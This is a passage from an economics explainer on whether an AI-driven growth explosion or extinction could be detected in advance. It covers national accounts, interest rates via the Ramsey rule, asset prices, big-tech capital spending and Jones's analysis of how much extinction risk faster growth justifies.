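The twelve series in the Transformation Tracker do not include his most useful sign, an end to the shortage of scientists and engineers. Li and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its coding agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. The figure measures running time, not useful research, and OpenAI acknowledged that people still had to steer the work. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading laboratories more than doubles each year, which also suggests that researchers remain scarce.

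### How late the data would be

A runaway inside AI laboratories could stay invisible in the national accounts for some time, because the accounts value a company's in-house research at cost. If AI made a laboratory's research ten times as productive for the same money, measured investment would not change. METR's study of Anthropic is consistent with this, since it found that the company's models were improving almost twice as fast as before while national TFP showed no break.

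Spending on chips and electricity would show up earlier, and the Tracker has mild evidence in both areas. But an investment boom that ended in disappointment would produce the same evidence. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) propose two signs that are more specific: the share of income that AI capital earns and the change in the cost of renting it. They find that the accounts mismeasure both, partly because companies use so much AI through the cloud.

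Once a laboratory's progress began to affect sales, the effect on the whole economy could grow quickly, for example if the AI industry were 1% of the economy and doubled its output every year while everything else grew 2% a year.

| Year | Growth of total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 8.9% |
| 5 | 15% |
| 6 | 24% |
| 7 | 38% |

Growth would look ordinary for the first two years and unusual in the third, and explosive growth would follow four years later. If an industry started at 0.1% of the economy, growth would look ordinary for about three more years, but the time between the first unusual year and explosive growth would be no longer.

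Acceleration across the whole economy would be much easier to detect in advance. Under the blow-up formula with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, an economy growing 6% a year would be 30 years from its singularity. Growth would take 24 of those years to reach 30% a year. Nordhaus's tests suit this slow, general acceleration but are poorly suited to a small industry that grows very fast, which is closer to what recent models of AI research describe.

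Better data from inside the laboratories would help only to a limited extent. Even Li and colleagues' ideal observer, who already knows the initial pace and the strength of any acceleration, needs many months to tell accelerating research from steady progress.

| Each discovery raises efficiency by | Discoveries needed | Average time to detect | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
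| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

An observer gets more warning when discoveries are small because they arrive more often. If discoveries become an eighth as large, the observer needs about four times as many, but they arrive roughly eight times as often, so the test takes about half as long.

An observer who didn't know the initial pace would probably need about 1.6 times as many discoveries, a figure that Li and colleagues derive but have not proved. That would cut the warning from ten months to about seven and a half if each discovery adds 1%, and from seven weeks to about two if each one doubles efficiency. An observer who also didn't know how strong the acceleration might be could never rule out a very weak one. Someone relying on the national accounts would get five or six quarterly growth figures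 in the whole 17 months, each about a month late and subject to revision.

Even perfect detection may leave too little time for a slow response. Suppose each discovery doubles efficiency, and a government needs a year to prepare and wants a 95% chance of being ready. It would have to start while the average wait for the next doubling was still at least 5.6 months. In Li and colleagues' example, the average wait starts at 4.5 months, so the government would have to begin preparing before there was any acceleration to detect.

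## Saving, prices and risk when a singularity is possible

People who expect a singularity to make them far richer soon, or to kill them, have little reason to save. If enough savers think this way, interest rates should rise years before any acceleration appears in the data. Models of this behaviour take the probability of a singularity as given. They require assumptions about how it would affect people's consumption and safety, but not about what superhuman minds would think.

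### What a later dollar is worth

Economists assume that people discount the future, which means they prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, partly because they may not live to enjoy the later one. They also assume diminishing marginal utility, meaning that an extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being the more that person already spends.

Suppose someone spends $40,000 this year and expects to spend $52,000 next year, which is 30% more. Under log utility, a common assumption, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to spending, so this person would need $1.30 next year to give up a dollar now. If they also discount next year by 1%, they would need about $1.31, an interest rate of 31%. If they expected to spend only 1% more next year, a rate of 2% would be enough.

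The general formula, known as the Ramsey rule, is

r = ρ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate (the rate after subtracting inflation), ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and g is the growth of consumption. Here γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and log utility is the case where γ is 1. A higher risk of death raises ρ.

### The argument from interest rates

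In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use this rule to ask whether investors expect transformative AI. They define it as AI that either makes world output grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. Their argument has five steps.

1. People who expect to be much richer save less or borrow more, so that they can enjoy some of the gain now.
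2. People who expect to die soon also save less, because they will not be there to spend the money.
3. With less saving and more borrowing, real interest rates rise before the event, on loans that run past its expected date.
4. Investors compete to profit from mistaken prices, so long-term rates reflect the best available forecast.
5. Long-term real rates are low, so either transformative AI is unlikely to arrive soon or the market is wrong.

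The first two steps move interest rates in the same direction, so the test works whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. Share prices are harder to interpret because extinction would make shares worthless, the company that builds the technology may not be listed, and higher interest rates reduce the present value of future profits.

An earlier forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish gives a simple example of the second step. If there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, a lender who gives up $10 now should ask for $20 back, an interest rate of 100%, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to collect the money.

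The post also calculates how much different forecasts should raise the real rate on a 30-year loan. It assumes log utility and a 15% chance that transformative AI causes extinction.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

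The interest rate rises by roughly the yearly chance of a growth explosion or extinction. A 50% chance within ten years is about 6.7% a year. Lenders charge extra interest for either event, much as they would for a default, because they would hardly need the money after a growth explosion and would not be alive to receive it after extinction. The predicted rate therefore barely depends on whether AI goes well. It rises only from 5.8% to 6.3% when the share of bad outcomes goes from 0% to 100%.

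By the same rule, a chance of 1% a year, or 26% over thirty years, adds only about one percentage point, so the signal can be weak.

### Does the rule hold, and what do rates imply?

Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over ten years, using a survey that covers 89 countries. They measured real rates with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and with ordinary bonds after subtracting forecast inflation. Each extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate 0.2 to 1 point higher, depending on the test, and about half a point higher on average.

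The relationship had the same direction in every test, but it was loose. When Chow and colleagues looked at changes over time, expected growth accounted for at most 10% of the variation in interest rates. None of these countries expected anything close to 30% growth, so applying the estimate to growth that fast also means extrapolating far beyond the data.

There is almost no direct evidence on how extinction risk affects interest rates. The best available studies concern individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education.

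At the end of 2022, the US 30-year real rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that the market was decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. By May 2026 the rate had risen to 2.7%, the figure used in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). If AI were the only cause, the increase would correspond to an added chance of roughly 1% a year.

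But interest rates also move for other reasons. Long-term real rates fell for three decades and then rose sharply after the post-pandemic inflation, as Rachel (2025) describes. Governments that need to sell more debt have to offer higher rates, as Silicon Continent's *r without g* points out. AI can also raise rates without any prospect of a singularity, because companies need capital to use it. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) list this demand for capital separately from the fall in saving.

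Chow and colleagues reply that growth of 30% a year would outweigh every other influence on interest rates. This argument is convincing if investors think such growth is likely within ten years, but not if they give it a 1% chance each year. The 30-year rate rose two percentage points in 2022 alone, a rise they themselves attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

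Even if few investors have thought seriously about a singularity, Chow and colleagues argue that a small number would be enough to move interest rates, because they could make a great deal of money by betting that rates will rise. A rise of three percentage points would cut the value of a fund of long-term inflation-linked bonds by about 60%, and the post estimates that at least $1 trillion is at stake in Treasury bonds. However, the bet pays only if other investors change their minds in time, since the winnings would be worth little once everyone was rich or dead. Anyone who makes the bet also has to withstand any losses while waiting. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still explaining why Silicon Valley's expectations of growth had not shown up in interest rates.

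Another problem is that extra money may stay just as valuable as people get richer. If a growth explosion brought treatments for ageing that nobody can buy today, people might save to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates, though extinction risk would still raise rates.

The bond market's reaction to AI news also fits the theory poorly. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi studied American bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means investors had come to expect slower growth or to consider an extreme outcome less likely.

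The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers a less pessimistic explanation. It argues that people who lend to the government gain from faster productivity growth, so good news about AI should lower yields. Wachter and Wachter estimate that with two extra percentage points of growth, America's debt would be 65% of GDP in thirty years instead of about 120%. The lower risk of default could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in rates.

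### What economists and forecasters expect

Low interest rates might also mean that investors expect powerful AI but not explosive growth. Most economists seem to hold that view. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same title.

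The median respondent in every group expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, slightly above the usual official forecasts of about 2%. In a "rapid" scenario, where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do now, economists forecast growth of only 3.5% a year, and the experts as a whole forecast about 4%. They expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall to AI.

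Experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. To explain their main forecasts, economists cited slow adoption, an ageing population, possible infrastructure shortages and the record of earlier technologies. These are reasonable grounds for doubting a sudden boom, but they are less persuasive for the decades after machines can do most work.

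If investors share the economists' view, even near-certainty about the rapid scenario would raise interest rates by less than one percentage point. This estimate assumes growth of 3.5% instead of 2% and uses the average relationship between growth and interest rates that Chow and colleagues found. Their test cannot detect belief in this scenario, because they define transformative AI as causing either 30% growth or extinction.

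### When the gains go to other people

The Ramsey rule treats everyone as one person whose consumption grows with the economy. If most people expect to lose their jobs to AI while a few owners become rich, they have a reason to save more. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates depend mainly on wealthy people, who would expect to gain, and that growth above 30% would have to benefit the whole economy.

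Later models show that unequal gains can push interest rates up or down. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so people compete to build up wealth beforehand and interest rates rise substantially. Blockworks points out that Maresca then wrote a second paper with the opposite result. Its abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), reports that growth rises from 2% to 11%, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return investors require on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

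Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models the singularity as a disaster for the households that set share prices. (AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline.) In the main example, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves these households' share of it, so their consumption falls by a quarter. The rest of total consumption goes to owners of private stakes in AI companies, which ordinary investors can't buy.

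Shares in listed AI companies partly insure households against a singularity. Their dividends more than triple in a singularity, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. Households are poorer in a singularity, and because γ is 4 in this model, each extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to them as before. They will therefore pay a high price for AI shares. The table gives each share's price divided by its yearly dividend.

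| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI shares if a fifth of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 20.5 |

The risk of extinction lowers the price of AI shares as insurance against a singularity, because nobody would be left to collect. High prices for these shares could reflect fear of a singularity as well as hope for one, but ordinary optimism about profits would also explain them.

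With the same numbers and no extinction risk, a 1% yearly chance of Chen's singularity lowers the interest rate on a safe bond by about two percentage points, because the bond pays when households most need money. This reverses the result in the model of Chow and colleagues, where a 1% chance raises the rate by one percentage point. The difference depends on whether bond buyers expect to gain or lose, which is much harder to establish than whether they expect AI to be powerful.

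Chen also considers government transfers. Suppose a larger singularity multiplies output by ten but cuts households' share of it to a twentieth of what it was, so that their consumption halves. If the government taxed AI owners at 30% and transferred the revenue to households, they would instead consume 3.5 times as much as before the singularity, even if 27% of the revenue were wasted. Chen also finds that households might block AI even when society as a whole would gain, but admits in the preface that this result is wrong as written and holds only without extinction risk.

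### What capital spending implies

Companies that build data centres are also betting on future growth, and their accounts show how much they have bet. Wachter and Wachter add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 |
| 2023 | 150 |
| 2024 | 226 |
| 2025 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 |

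They then ask how productive AI would have to become for this spending to break even. In their model, the capital a firm wants is proportional to its productivity, so a firm that wants 2.7 times as much capital must expect to be 2.7 times as productive.

A quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so if spending of $155 billion just replaced it in 2022, the original stock was $620 billion. Let m be the factor by which productivity rises. Firms expand the stock to m times its old size in the first year and replace what wears out in the next three. Total spending over the four years, as a multiple of the original stock, is then

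0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m = 1.75m − 0.75

Actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times the original stock, which makes m about 2.7.

For the following years, Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further booms | Their name for it | Probability | Gain in GDP by 2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
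| None | Moderate | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| One | Transformative | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Two | Singularity | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

Wachter and Wachter's "singularity" adds about 7% a year to growth, far less than explosive growth requires, and one boom does not help cause the next. The 2.7-fold gain comes from the spending figures, but Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances to represent maximum uncertainty. The larger gains in the table are therefore scenarios, not expectations that investors have revealed.

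The 2.7-fold gain is only what would justify the spending. Three-quarters of the total is forecasts and estimates for 2026 and 2027. Managers may be overspending in a bubble, as many did when they laid too much optical fibre in the late 1990s. Each firm may also be building for a market that only one of them can win. Wachter and Wachter checked this last possibility by assuming each firm expected to be the sole survivor, and the required gain still ranged from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle.

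They put the chance of a boom after 2030 at about 4% a year. The high price of American shares relative to dividends implies that dividends will grow about 7% a year, and a 4% annual chance of a 2.7-fold gain produces roughly that growth on average. This assumes the AI sector grows at the rate implied for the whole stock market.

The model gives another reason why interest rates might reveal little. Once AI dominates the economy, and with γ at 3, the expected return on shares rises by 3.7 percentage points, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point. The rest of the increase in the return on shares is compensation for risk. People have less reason to stop saving when growth comes in rare jumps than when they can count on the same average growth.

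### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Growth and extinction risk push interest rates in the same direction, but a society deciding whether to build the technology has to weigh the growth against the risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates how much extinction risk that society should accept. Judging by what people in the United States will pay to reduce their risk of death, a year of life there is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption.

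Suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of extinction. If a year of life is initially worth six times annual consumption, the risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile at first. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption, and they should stop using AI when it is worth ten times their annual consumption. Under log utility, that takes 40 years. Over that period, consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is one in three.

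If γ is 2, society should stop using AI after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the loss from that risk starts at 12% and society should not use AI at all, whichever value of γ is right.

The difference between the two values of γ comes from whether well-being has an upper limit. With γ at 2, Jones's assumptions make the well-being from a year of life equal to

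7 − 1/c

where c is consumption relative to today's. The value is 6 today and would be 7 with infinite consumption. A singularity could therefore add at most 1, while extinction would take away all 6. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the highest acceptable risk would be one in seven, or 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide much of the same gain, which halves the cut-off to 7.1%.

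Log utility has no upper limit, so infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction that society should accept for 10% growth or an immediate singularity. In the last two columns, AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Singularity | 10% growth and longer lives | Singularity and longer lives |
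|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, infinite consumption is worth little more than 10% growth, but longer lives raise the cut-offs greatly. An extra year of life doesn't lose its value as people get richer, so it directly offsets the years that extinction might take away.

Economists can't determine γ from interest rates. In the Ramsey rule, the average slope that Chow and colleagues found would put γ at about 0.5, a value at which society should accept almost any risk for infinite consumption. But that estimate comes from small differences in ordinary growth, which provide very little evidence about the value of unlimited wealth.

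Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the cut-offs for a singularity. Without longer lives, they fall to 3.1% and 0.9% for γ of 2 and 3, because extinction would destroy a long future in which people would have become rich anyway. With longer lives, they rise above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. That figure depends partly on assuming a fixed birth rate, so the population grows faster for ever once fewer people die. In a simpler example with a constant number of births, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

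All these cut-offs compare using AI now with never using it. Jones notes that waiting may be better if safety research can reduce the risk. With γ at 2, a singularity with a 5% risk of extinction is below the 7.1% cut-off, but in Jones's model it would still be slightly better to wait ten years if that halved the risk. If AI would also double life expectancy, the same delay would do more harm than good, because many people would die while they waited.

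In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, because extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing. On their view, the acceptable risks are lower.
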